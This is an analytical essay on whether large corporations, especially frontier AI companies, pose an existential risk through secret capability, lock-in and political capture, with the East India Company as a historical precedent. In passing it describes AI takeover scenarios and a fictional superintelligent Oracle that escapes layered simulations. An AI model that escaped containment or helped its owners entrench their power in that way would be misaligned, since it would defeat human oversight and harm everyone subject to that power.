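# Private corporations as an existential risk: secret capability, lock-in and political capture

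## What the claim is, and how it arose in transhumanist writing

Some writers on existential risk and on transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to enhance human bodies and minds, argue that a private corporation could endanger civilisation. A large company, or a few acting together, might do so by holding capabilities that outsiders don't know about, becoming impossible to displace, or capturing the governments that should restrain it. The claim covers corporations in general, but most recent literature is about companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

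### Definitions

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes it as a risk of an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect (one person, a locality or the whole world) and how severe they are (endurable or terminal). Existential risks are both global and terminal. A global catastrophic risk is less severe, since humanity might still recover, but it also involves very great harm worldwide. Bostrom's examples of recoverable global harms include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years.

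A company has little to gain from killing everybody, though one might do it by accident. So the claim about corporations depends mostly on the second half of the definition, which covers curtailed potential. Bostrom listed permanent enslavement alongside genocide among the terminal harms that can befall a single people, because in both cases the victims permanently lose the chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. If all of humanity lost that chance, the harm would be global and terminal even if nobody died.

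That condition differs from the ten-year Reich in how long it lasts. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, has become extremely hard or impossible to reverse. The closest parallel in Bostrom's paper is a world government that advanced surveillance or mind-control technology has made "stable against insurrections". Anyone who calls a corporation an existential risk therefore has to argue that its dominance would be permanent. Evidence that the company is enormous, cruel, or currently above the law supports, at most, the claim that it could cause a global catastrophe.

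Power is unaccountable when the people it affects cannot force its holder to explain, correct or give up its use. This is separate from lock-in. A junta that falls after five years had unaccountable power without lock-in, while a constitution that nobody can amend is locked in even if honest courts apply it. For the claim about corporations to hold, their power must be both unaccountable and locked in.

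The definition also contains a value judgement. Bostrom measured humanity's potential partly by its chance of growing into "posthumanity", minds and bodies far beyond present human abilities, so a peaceful world that permanently stopped developing would also count as a catastrophe. Bostrom granted that nobody can say which narrow futures are disasters without first deciding what is desirable. A reader with no interest in becoming posthuman can still agree that permanent subjection would be a disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a later scholarly review, still includes dystopias in the category but describes them as "more esoteric" members.

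### Three routes from size to catastrophe

Secret capability means that a company builds something powerful and tells nobody, so outsiders can neither prepare a defence nor write rules against it. Lock-in occurs when customers, armies and treasuries come to need the company, or when its rivals fall too far behind to catch up. Political capture occurs when the company's money, expertise and staff shape the decisions of the officials who are supposed to control it. Its familiar, milder form is regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve the industry they exist to restrain.

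Secret capability, lock-in and political capture each make the others easier. Hiding a capability gives a company time to build a lead before anyone reacts, and the profits from an unassailable position can pay for political influence. A captured government will not demand disclosure or break the company up. Hauke Hillebrandt argued in 2019 that large corporations are a catastrophic risk in themselves, and some researchers add that AI would make it technically possible for a company to hold its position permanently, since software can keep carrying out its owner's instructions without ageing or changing sides. A leak, a rival's breakthrough or a lost election could still break this cycle, and as far as anyone knows, no company has yet completed it on a world scale.

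In AI, the argument is about frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. Internal deployment is such a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can also use it, and is the obvious way to use a capability in secret. An open-weight model has published trained parameters, so others can run it without permission. Publishing the parameters weakens secrecy and lock-in, but it also makes the model available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

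### Joy and Bostrom

The trade-off between monopoly and misuse is older than the AI companies. In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) wrote that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century came largely out of government laboratories, while genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were coming "almost exclusively" from corporations, which faced competitive pressure and had no profit to gain from publicising the dangers. Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, drew much the same contrast for AI in NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026). He said that the US government has plenty of people who understand rockets and nuclear weapons, but that AI developed largely without government research and officials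 are "playing catch-up".

Joy proposed relinquishment, an agreement to give up certain lines of research, but saw that secrecy would make compliance hard to verify. Inspectors can detect nuclear tests by measuring the radioactivity they release. Work in the newer fields is harder to check because it does not divide neatly into commercial and military, and because it goes on inside firms that guard their proprietary information. Joy expected strong resistance to inspection and asked scientists and engineers to blow the whistle where necessary, "even at high personal cost".

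A footnote in Joy's essay repeats David Forrest's argument about externalities, the costs or benefits of an activity that fall on people who are not party to it. Harmful externalities are usually handled by making the responsible firm pay. But no nanotechnology developer could pay for a destroyed biosphere, so liability law would not work and only government regulation would be left, which Joy did not find comforting. The same reasoning applies to any product that could cause more damage than its maker could pay for. It also makes political capture more serious, because there is no other safeguard if the regulator fails.

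Two passages that Joy quoted come closer to describing corporate domination than Joy's own arguments do. In one, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford them, with government taxation as the main protection for biological humans. In the other, Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wrote that if people keep control of the machines, "a tiny elite" will control the large systems and will not need anyone else once machines do all the work. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

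Joy's main fear, however, was that individuals and small groups could soon do what only states had done before, because the new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials. Frontier AI has so far developed differently, since training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power and a few firms own most of it. Concentration of power is therefore at least as natural a worry as its spread to extremists. The two worries sometimes call for opposite remedies. For example, publishing a technology breaks a monopoly on it but also makes it available to lone attackers.

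Bostrom's paper, published two years after Joy's essay, sorts existential disasters into four classes. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch" humanity survives but never reaches posthumanity, in a "shriek" it reaches only a very narrow and undesirable version, and in a "whimper" a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what people value. Bostrom classed a takeover by a small group as a shriek. If a few people controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals, he wrote, they might form a world government, and the future might then reflect only the "idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". Without calculating either likelihood, Bostrom gave shrieks a "substantial probability" and thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

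Bostrom came closest to mentioning companies with the word "owners". In the paper's scenarios of domination, the final ruler is usually a world government, so a firm that won control would have become a state. People who think governments are the greater danger can therefore cite the paper as fairly as people who fear corporations. Bostrom also did not treat concentrated power as bad in itself. In an appendix, he argued that perhaps only a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, could stop competition from gradually eliminating the activities people care about. His examples of a singleton were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence.

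### Hypercorps and Firewall

Companies took on a central role in *Eclipse Phase* (2009), a tabletop roleplaying game from Posthuman Studios. It is set after a war with rogue AIs has left Earth a wasteland and scattered the survivors across the solar system. "Hypercorps", short for hypercorporations, back the oligarchies that run the inner planets. The players usually belong to Firewall, a secret network that works against "existential risks", a term the rulebook uses for threats to the survival of the enhanced human species. Its list of such threats includes engineered plagues, nanotechnology swarms, terrorists, rogue AIs and aliens, but not hypercorps. In the game's stories, hypercorps build or hide the source of the danger.

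All three routes appear in the setting. A separate text, Eclipse Phase's *Hypercorporations*, explains that the hypercorps moved off Earth to escape oversight and that research there put them years ahead of their earthbound competitors. One of them paid dissidents to bomb oil refineries, then dissolved its assets through channels that no court could reach. Banks influence or own the governments of space habitats, and members of a ruling Hypercorp Council hold stakes in it of up to 17 per cent. The ideal hypercorp is tiny, often with fewer than a dozen people. It is dangerous because no law can reach it, which differs from the claim that corporations are dangerous because of their size.

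One of the game's adventures, by the existential-risk researcher Anders Sandberg, is about corporate secrecy. Naos, a minor hypercorp that is losing ground to Martian start-ups, decides to build an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. This is highly illegal, so the company hides the project on a remote moon of Saturn. It hires a covert team to seize the base of a small cult there and staffs the laboratory with copies of its own researchers, whose minds it has edited so that they cannot reveal whom they work for. The Oracle breaks out through many layers of simulated worlds, concludes that the real question was whether anyone can make a safe oracle, and reports "No". Firewall starts investigating only because a detector had picked up stray radiation from the company's emergency self-destruct device, an antimatter warhead, some five months earlier.

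*Eclipse Phase* is fiction, so it is evidence only of what people in this milieu worried about, and even that evidence needs some care. According to its entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the game remixes ideas from novelists such as Charles Stross and Greg Egan. Its lead developer dedicated the rulebook to "visionaries, especially the anarchists and transhumanists", and anarchists tend to cast companies as villains. Bostrom had also warned of a "good-story bias", the tendency to overrate any future that would make a good film, and a ruthless company with a secret laboratory would make one.

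### Does transhumanism serve the companies?

In *Whose Singularity?*, Andrew Davis (2021) argues that the transhumanist idea of the Singularity helps to build "corporate sovereignty", a world in which business corporations are the highest authority over social life and answer to no democratic process. Davis uses "Singularity" to mean the total merger of human minds with machines, intended to keep people relevant once AI outstrips them. Davis starts from the premise that technologies always serve somebody's agenda. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and executives such as Peter Thiel describe general AI as a stage of evolution, which Davis argues hides the fact that particular companies are building it for their own ends. Davis also draws on the scholar Joshua Barkan's point that states gave corporations the rights of citizens without the matching duties. Corporations also outlive their members,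 some executives hope to live for ever, and some firms are exploring floating settlements outside any country's waters. Davis sees in this combination a ruling class that would never have to hand over its power.

The part about immortality is the weakest because it rests largely on public remarks and press reports. Davis admits that corporate secrecy makes some of the projects impossible to verify in detail, and calls the whole outcome possible rather than probable. The point about accountability does not depend on anyone's wish to live forever, and it is much older than transhumanism. Davis cites an 1825 letter in which Thomas Jefferson feared an aristocracy founded on banks and "monied incorporations".

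Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, made a different complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the dominant approach to the subject rests on transhumanism, longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most) and a form of utilitarianism. In their view, few people hold these beliefs, and a small, unrepresentative group should not decide for everyone else which risks count. Their criticism applies to Bostrom's definition, because whoever decides what humanity's "potential" is also decides what counts as losing it.

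Transhumanists can reply that some of them were among the first to name the danger. Joy, who was not a transhumanist, pointed to corporate laboratories in 2000, but in 2002 Bostrom described owners imposing their private values on the whole future, nearly two decades before Davis wrote. The *Eclipse Phase* rulebook also describes many transhumanists as working for "universal access to and democratic control of" the new technologies. This shows that transhumanists did not ignore the problem, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that their ideas are useful to companies. Bostrom's policy advice covered treaties, pre-emptive action by states and the order in which technologies should arrive, but not the governance of firms. He recommended reaching superintelligence early because he thought it would reduce other risks, and an AI company could quote that advice in its own defence. He also recommended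 pursuing surveillance technology vigorously, although he named surveillance in the same paper as a way to make a tyranny permanent.

By late 2026 the worry had spread well beyond this circle. In September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk (Anews, *UN human rights chief warns of 'handful of men' controlling AI*, 2026). On 19 November he said that five companies owned more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with virtually no accountability, and asked "who decides what chances we take?" (The Straits Times, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*). Gates told *The Economist* that history will be "stunned" by how much power Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI hold, and called on governments to step in (Hindustan Times, *'History will be stunned'*).

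## The 2019 argument that large corporations are a catastrophic risk in themselves

Hauke Hillebrandt (2019) argued in *Corporate Global Catastrophic Risks (C-GCRs)* that the ordinary growth of companies could become catastrophic, even without hidden laboratories or superintelligence. The paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Hillebrandt called the argument "very uncertain and speculative" and rested it on four premises: corporations keep getting larger, and their power, their capture of regulators and the externalities they cause all grow exponentially. If all four hold, the harm that big, poorly regulated companies cause will eventually reach the scale of a global catastrophe.

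That would still fall short of an existential risk, since nothing in the premises makes the harm permanent. The conclusion also doesn't quite follow. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any fixed threshold, but for many harms (though not extinction) the threshold rises, because a richer world can absorb and repair more damage. If harm and the world economy both grow by 3 per cent a year, harm remains the same share of the economy. One reader of the post observed that Microsoft's market value had roughly doubled since its peak in 2000, but that world output had nearly doubled too. Hillebrandt's argument therefore requires companies and their harms to grow faster than the rest of the economy.

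The most thorough critic was Larks, a pseudonymous commenter and former equity analyst, who replied eight days later. Hillebrandt had cited the rise in revenues of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, from 58 to 73 per cent of US GDP as evidence of growth. Larks objected that revenue and GDP measure different things. A firm that makes and installs solar panels records revenue once, when the customer pays. If a regulator splits it into a manufacturer and an installer, both record revenue from the same panels, so breaking up companies would make corporate power appear to rise by this measure. The ratio also includes sales abroad. Larks added that firms have reasons to stop growing once they reach an efficient size, and that a company's share price often falls when it announces an acquisition.

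Hillebrandt accepted that such limits exist but thought the incentives to grow were slightly stronger. He said he had meant to compare the largest companies with the largest states, and that a global list would have served better. According to Fortune (2026), the world's 500 largest companies took in $43.1 trillion in 2025, equal to more than a third of world GDP. The double counting that Larks described also affects that figure.

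### Walmart and Australia

Hillebrandt inferred companies' power from their size using a ranking by three political scientists at the University of Amsterdam. *States versus Corporations* (Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk, 2017) ranks governments and companies together, using tax and other revenue for governments and sales revenue for companies. The idea is that a company's revenue minus its profit is its budget for pursuing its aims, much as tax revenue is a state's budget. Of the 100 largest actors in 2016, 71 were companies and 29 were states. Hillebrandt put the companies' combined budgets at $10 trillion and the states' at $18 trillion. Walmart, with $482 billion, ranked above Spain and Australia.

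Babic and colleagues did not use GDP because it counts only the value added at each stage of production and governments only partly control it. They called their own measure a "crude proxy for power or influence" and pointed out that states held the first nine places. Those nine states together took in about $13.4 trillion, more than all 71 companies. Their table lists revenue without subtracting profit, but this matters little on average, since profit is only about 8 per cent of revenue in Fortune's latest totals. Ownership matters more, because the three largest companies after Walmart (State Grid, China National Petroleum and Sinopec) all belong to the Chinese state. The list therefore counts some of China's power as corporate power.

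Larks thought the comparison with Australia absurd even for a private company such as Walmart. By Larks's count, Australia had ten frigates, two destroyers, six submarines, more than 100 combat aircraft and 30,000 active soldiers, and might be able to conscript more. It held around 40,000 people in prison, collected taxes from almost everybody and could bar whole groups of foreigners from entering. Walmart had no warships or prisons, had to offer goods in return for money, and depended on the US government to deal with shoplifters.

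Large corporations also have less spending power than their revenue suggests. Hillebrandt described Shell's $272 billion of revenue as its budget for selling fossil fuels, but most of it went on physical inputs such as oil for its refineries. Larks estimated Shell's selling and administrative costs at about $11 billion. Hillebrandt had also argued that pensions and other entitlements tie up state budgets. Larks replied that states choose to pay these benefits, whereas McDonald's has to keep buying ingredients such as potatoes.

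Hillebrandt conceded the point about Shell's inputs and called Australia's advantages telling. He kept revenue as a rough model, partly because he had found no better dataset. He also answered that companies can coerce people too, since their choice of suppliers can in effect keep many people in modern slavery. That is real power, but it works through suppliers and through states that fail to enforce their own laws. A few companies once had armies and tax collectors, but a state had granted or tolerated those powers, which revenue alone does not confer.

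The ranking also gives little support to the premise that corporate power grows exponentially. In 2016 the campaign group Global Justice Now counted 69 companies among the 100 largest economic entities, up from 63 a year earlier. It warned that at this rate giant corporations would entirely dominate the world "within a generation" (Common Dreams, 2016). Six more companies a year would have pushed the last state off the list by about 2022. But when *Top 100 Economies* (Martins, 2026) repeated the exercise ten years after the 2016 count, it found 67 companies, and states held the first 12 places. Walmart was still ahead of Australia, with $681 billion against $631 billion.

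The count can stay flat while the very largest companies grow, and Fortune saw "unprecedented consolidation of power at the top" in its 2026 list. The two rankings are also hard to compare in detail because the newer figures usually include regional governments. But Martins concluded that the pattern had continued, and warned that revenue measures economic scale, not political authority or even market power.

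### Splitting a company with two factories

Hillebrandt's long list of corporate harms included obesity, tobacco, factory farming and the 2008 financial crisis, which by his figures cost each American household between $50,000 and $120,000. He also argued that companies had helped to weaken the Biological Weapons Convention by lobbying against its verification rules. He accepted that big companies had done more good than harm, but he worried that profit and welfare never match perfectly, and that a company pursuing profit hard enough will turn even a small mismatch into large damage.

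Larks replied that none of this shows harm growing faster than the companies themselves. If harm merely keeps pace with size, what matters is the total amount of industry, and it makes no difference whether one company or fifty own it. Suppose that a company with *n* factories causes *n*^*k* units of harm, where *k* says how steeply harm rises with size. Take a company with two factories and split it into two companies with one each:

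| How harm rises with size | One company, two factories | Two companies, one factory each |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than size (*k* = 0.5) | 1.4 units | 2 units |
| In step with size (*k* = 1) | 2 units | 2 units |
| Faster than size (*k* = 2) | 4 units | 2 units |

Splitting the company helps only in the last case. Factory smoke belongs in the middle row, since two chimneys emit the same amount whoever owns them. Larks thought small firms might pollute slightly more because they are often slower to adopt new technology, which would put factory smoke in the top row.

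Hillebrandt admitted that some harms do not increase with company size. He still suspected that large companies are better at profiting from harms they don't have to pay for, as they are at most things, but said this intuition might be biased. Lobbying is a plausible example, because a company that dominates its industry keeps most of the gain from a weaker rule and so has more reason to lobby for it. But he noted in his post that smaller firms routinely pool their money in trade associations, which can let fifty companies lobby almost as effectively as a single dominant company.

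His evidence for the premise on regulatory capture was also weaker than the word "exponentially" implies. He cited a fall in the average corporate tax rate from 47 per cent in 1980 to 23 per cent in 2018, and cuts of about 40 per cent in the staff of US congressional committees and the government's audit office between 1979 and 2005. When a reader asked for evidence of exponential growth, he said that he had not modelled it. He had suggested that corporate lobbying budgets could grow to the size of Apple's marketing budget, over $1 billion a year. The largest corporate spender on US lobbying in 2018, Google's parent company Alphabet, spent just under $23 million, and would have had to spend more than forty times as much to reach that level. Larks gave a far higher multiple because of an arithmetical error.

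Harm could also rise faster than company size if a dangerous project had a high minimum cost. If developing a weapon or training an AI model costs more than a half-sized company can raise, splitting the company prevents the project unless the halves form a joint venture. In that case, though, the danger comes from the project, and a much larger company that only sells groceries would not pose it.

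### Taking power from companies and giving it to states

Hillebrandt preferred taxing large companies more effectively to breaking them up. The original post called breakups politically hopeless, and his revised version of *Corporate Global Catastrophic Risks (C-GCRs)* says that limiting corporate size is not a good policy. One tax scheme would require a company to declare the value of its local subsidiary, pay tax on that figure, and sell the subsidiary to anyone who offered the declared price. A company that declared too little would risk losing the business.

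Another proposal was for governments to buy shares in every large company and spend the dividends on regulating those companies. The team overseeing Apple, for example, would grow as Apple grew. Spreading ownership more widely would also mean that the people who profit from a harm more often suffer from it too, which would give them a reason to vote against it as shareholders.

A reader objected that regulators whose budgets depend on an industry's profits have a motive to go easy on it. Hillebrandt thought the effect would be small, because officials' salaries would not depend on dividends and no single regulator can move the share prices of a whole industry. He also suggested a variation in which the European Union would take the roughly $10 billion it had fined Google, invest it in technology shares, and pay for digital regulation from the dividends. That would reward regulators for imposing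 fines, but they might still receive nothing from a company during its years of fastest growth, because companies that put all their money into expansion pay no dividends.

Larks's broader objection was that taking power from companies means giving it to someone else, and that most of these remedies would give it to governments. Larks argued that states were already the most powerful actors in the world, even by the revenue measure, and had repeatedly brought humanity to the brink of nuclear war. Larks also noted that the post mentioned the Fukushima nuclear accident but not the worse one at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and cited research finding that publicly owned facilities broke American pollution law significantly more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized.

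Hillebrandt agreed that states had historically created more risk than companies. He described his politics as very free-market and said he had mainly wanted people who work on global risks to pay attention to corporate power as well. The revised version refers to 71 of the 100 actors "with the most revenue/power" rather than 71 of the 100 most powerful. But it keeps all four premises and the claim that corporations are a bigger threat than states. Neither version has a section defending this last claim, and after his concession it is the hardest part of the argument to believe. He might still be right about the future if the most dangerous technologies now originate in private laboratories.

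### Are corporations a slow form of AI?

Hillebrandt ended by likening corporations to "optimization demons", systems that pursue a goal of their own at the expense of everything else people value. Two science-fiction writers had made a similar comparison in December 2017. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that technologists who imagine an AI destroying the world to achieve some trivial goal are describing their own companies. Chiang wrote that people already live among machines that lack all insight, and "we just call them corporations". He was far more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about an AI waking up.

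In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the published text of a conference talk, Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Whatever a company sells, it needs revenue to survive, so companies with very different purposes all end up seeking revenue. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. The car, oil, road-building and insurance industries cause about 1.25 million road deaths a year as a side effect. Regulation made cars much safer, but Stross thought it often fails, either because the industry captures the regulator or because the rules arrive years too late.

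One of his figures is evidence against lock-in. The typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by 2017. When a company ends, a buyer may keep its assets and managers, but an institution that lasts less than 20 years is unlikely to hold power permanently.

Chiang used the resemblance between companies and AI to dismiss fears about AI. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this a misuse of analogy in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers that may disregard human values even when they know about them. But he pointed out that a fusion power plant also resembles a star, and nobody concludes that fusion power plants are impossible. Likewise, even if advanced AI would be deadly, it does not follow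 that a company is deadly because it too pursues a goal.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, describes where the comparison fails. Companies far outperform individuals on work that they can divide among many people. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one engineer could. Companies cannot divide strategy in this way. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than to pick its best player. A company also cannot think faster than the people in it. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that companies are AIs made of people but calls them poor ones, because they pass information down a hierarchy much better than up it. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI risk, likewise considers corporations superintelligent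 only in a limited, collective sense.

The people inside a company also restrain it. Executives can go to prison or lose their reputations, and someone who arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive would take most of the legal risk and receive little of the benefit. Arbital grants that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their staff would still refuse to join a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. Rivals, trading partners and governments restrain the company from outside, and they are at least as clever and work at the same speed.

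Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, used the comparison to test the case for AI risk. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she took the standard argument that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity and replaced "AI" with "corporation". In her version, corporations pursue goals, such as maximising revenue, that differ from humanity's and would be ruinous if pursued without limit. The conclusion is that corporations will gradually take control of the future, because they can do far more than any individual. Grace wrote that the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but that people don't generally regard those problems as existentially deadly. Anyone who objects that companies consist of people, or are not clever or coherent enough, has to add corresponding conditions to the argument about AI.

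Grace assumed without trying to prove that corporations can be contained, so a reader who shares Hillebrandt's fears can reject that premise. Large companies have existed for centuries without ending civilisation, which supports Grace's assumption. But one reply to Grace is that the record of governments is a better test, because governments can be more powerful than companies. The US and Chinese governments are much larger than any company. Governments built the nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times, and some have disastrously seized enormous power over their own people. No government has yet ruled everyone or lasted for ever, although new technology might make that possible.

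The same reply includes a less comforting explanation for companies' good record. Governments would not let a company keep nuclear weapons, and some companies might well have built an arsenal if they could. The most powerful governments may also hold back any company that threatens to become a rival. If so, the record shows that a stronger state can contain companies when it is willing to. The record is weak evidence about a company that has captured the state or moved so far ahead that the state cannot keep up.

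Restraint by employees could also fail. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined companies that automate until they contain no people, yet keep trading with one another and mining resources so they can grow and mine more. He admitted he had probably taken the idea too far, but even partial automation would remove some of the employees who might refuse an order or report a crime, and software could act faster than any regulator. Revenue is a poor guide to this danger, because a high-revenue company like Walmart, with more than two million employees, depends on the cooperation of far more people than a company with a few thousand staff and many AI systems.

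## Two precedents: the East India Company and Exxon's climate research

The English East India Company had its own soldiers and tax collectors and ruled much of India for about a century, so it is the obvious precedent for a company with the coercive power of a state. The oil company Exxon is a precedent for a company with private knowledge of a worldwide danger. Its scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, but its executives later told the public that such forecasts were unreliable.

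### From a trading charter to the taxes of Bengal

The East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter and a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also allowed it to found colonies and wage war, as the historian William Dalrymple notes in a 2026 essay in DT Next.

The monopoly depended on the government's goodwill. Bogart's *East Indian Monopoly and Limited Access in England* describes how the Company lost it in 1697, when King William III needed money for a war with France. The Company offered to lend £500,000, but a rival syndicate offered £2 million, and Parliament gave the syndicate the exclusive right to the trade. The Company recovered its monopoly by merging with the syndicate in 1709 and lending the Crown another £1.2 million without interest. From then on the law guaranteed the monopoly for fixed periods. To end it, the government had to let the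 period run out, give three years' notice and repay the £3.2 million it owed the Company.

At first the Company kept only a few guards at its trading posts. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* dates the growth of its armies to the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. Better training and weapons let its troops beat much larger forces, and at Buxar in 1764 about 7,000 of them defeated nearly 40,000 opponents. In 1765 the weakened Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes and customs duties in Bengal, India's richest province. The Company could then use taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the mid-1850s it governed two thirds of the subcontinent.

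Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, used this history to warn about AI companies in his Bloomberg column *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). He describes a corporation that minted coins, ran courts and answered only to its shareholders. Most of the column's figures are close to those historians give, but some need a date or a qualification.

The column puts the deaths in the Bengal famine of 1769 to 1770 at between one and ten million. Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*, gives the same range, which is wide because nobody counted the dead. Dalrymple estimates that perhaps a fifth of the province's people died. Drought and crop failure started the famine, and both historians accuse the Company of making it worse through negligence. Mukunda more specifically accuses it of raising taxes while people were starving, a charge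 Dalrymple's essay does not mention.

The column's figure of some 260,000 men comes from a later period than the Company's takeover of Bengal. The encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* puts the Company's three armies at about 18,000 men in total in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805. Dalrymple gives 200,000 for 1803, roughly twice the size of the British Army, and the National Army Museum gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century. Whichever count is right, the Company took over Bengal with less than an eighth of its later army, so a government that waited for the army to grow that large before acting would have been decades late.

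Historians disagree more about how many members of Parliament had ties to the Company. Mukunda writes that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held the Company's stock or drew its pay in the 1770s. Dalrymple says that around 40 per cent of members held stock at the time of the crisis of 1772. The two figures can't both be right for the same years, because Mukunda's group includes every stockholder and so should be at least as large as Dalrymple's. Bogart counts only the members who represented the Company's interests, which is probably more useful, and finds more than 60 by the 1780s, or about one in nine.

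MPs' ignorance of India also helped the Company. Bowen (2009) reports in *The policy-makers* that only nineteen of the members elected in 1768 had been there, and seven of those were Company directors. Until 1772 or 1773, most MPs regarded Indian policy as the Company's internal business and saw no role for themselves in it, even though plenty of printed material on India was available and Parliament had held its first inquiry into the Company in 1767.

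### Eighty-eight years from the famine to the Crown

Parliament took control in stages:

| Year | What changed | Years after 1770 |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A government loan, and an Act reforming how the Company was run | 3 |
| 1784 | An Act giving ministers more power over the Company | 14 |
| 1813 | The end of its monopoly of trade with India | 43 |
| 1833 | The end of its commercial business | 63 |
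| 1858 | The transfer of its territory and army to the Crown | 88 |

The first correction came quickly because the Company ran out of money. War in India was the main cause, according to Bogart, but the government had also been taking £400,000 a year from the Company since the late 1760s. In 1772 the directors asked for help. Dalrymple argues that Parliament had to agree because British public credit depended heavily on the Company's stock. The state lent the Company £1.4 million, which it repaid by 1777.

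Parliament also passed the Tea Act of 1773 to help the Company clear its warehouses by shipping unsold tea directly to America, and colonists in Boston threw the tea into the harbour. A law written to help one company thus contributed to Britain's loss of the thirteen colonies. Dalrymple attributes the loss to the Act, which is too strong because the colonists had other grievances.

Over the next few years, the Company resisted government pressure. In Bogart's account, the prime minister, Lord North, asked it for a loan of £2 million in return for renewing its monopoly, reduced the demand to £1.4 million, and threatened to end the charter when it refused. In 1781 North settled for a single payment of £400,000, which the Company did not pay in full. Britain needed the Company's army to defend India against the French. In 1783 Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, proposed a bill to increase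 government control of the Company. Directors and shareholders joined the king to defeat it in the House of Lords, which helped bring down the government.

The Company's victory did not last long, because William Pitt's new government passed its own India Act in 1784. *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937) notes that the system this Act created did not change fundamentally until 1858. Although the Company had helped to bring down one government, it could not stop the next from regulating it. It conquered most of its empire during the 74 years it operated under that regulation.

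The impeachment trial of Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general, began in the House of Lords in 1788 and ended in his acquittal in 1795. Parliament did not decide to replace Company rule until 1857, when the Company's own Indian soldiers mutinied and Indian rulers and thousands of ordinary people joined them. Dalrymple puts the whole effort at 85 years, the time from the first Act to the last.

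Every correction to the Company's conduct came from London. The people of Bengal, who had suffered the harm, had no vote in Parliament and no shares in the Company, and could change its conduct only by rebelling. But the British state had reasons to leave the Company alone. According to the National Army Museum, customs duties on the Company's imports at one time provided a tenth of the government's revenue.

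The transfer to the Crown was also a poor remedy for Indians. Dalrymple writes that their economic exploitation "continued much as before". Parliament had removed the Company from power but kept the empire it had built. The same history could be used to argue that governments are the greater danger, since a state chartered the Company, protected it, profited from it and finally took over its army. People under Company rule were subject to unaccountable power for longer than most lifetimes. But that rule was neither global nor permanent, and human survival never depended on it.

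### How well does the Company fit AI firms?

Mukunda begins with the 2026 G7 summit in France, where executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sat with the member countries' leaders as if they were peers. He argues that everyone can become richer at once but not more powerful, so if the executives, who represent themselves and their investors, gain power, the leaders who represent everyone else lose some. Politicians issue the invitations for now, but Mukunda warns that this "could one day run the other way" and wants governments to limit the industry's power before it does.

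Mukunda does not think competition would solve the problem. The column argues that the companies' valuations make sense only if one of them gains a monopoly, and that if none does, they will compete for power with one another as well as with the state. It cites as signs of this their political spending and their military work, including a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for OpenAI. An invitation to a summit is weak evidence, though, because a guest has no vote and the hosts need not invite them again.

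The charter is one important difference. No state has given an AI company the right to collect taxes or wage war, so these companies start with far less legal power than the East India Company did. The Company also did not answer only to its shareholders, as Mukunda claims, because Parliament could end its privileges. The charter's expiry dates helped Parliament by forcing both sides to negotiate every twenty years or so. An ordinary company can exist indefinitely without renewal, so a legislature that wants to restrain it has to find a majority without a deadline.

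A strong state can still bring a very large company under control, and quickly. Dalrymple gives the example of Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. Within days, the authorities cancelled the flotation of his financial firm, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. They later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. But a government that acts this way after a critical speech is a poor example of accountable power.

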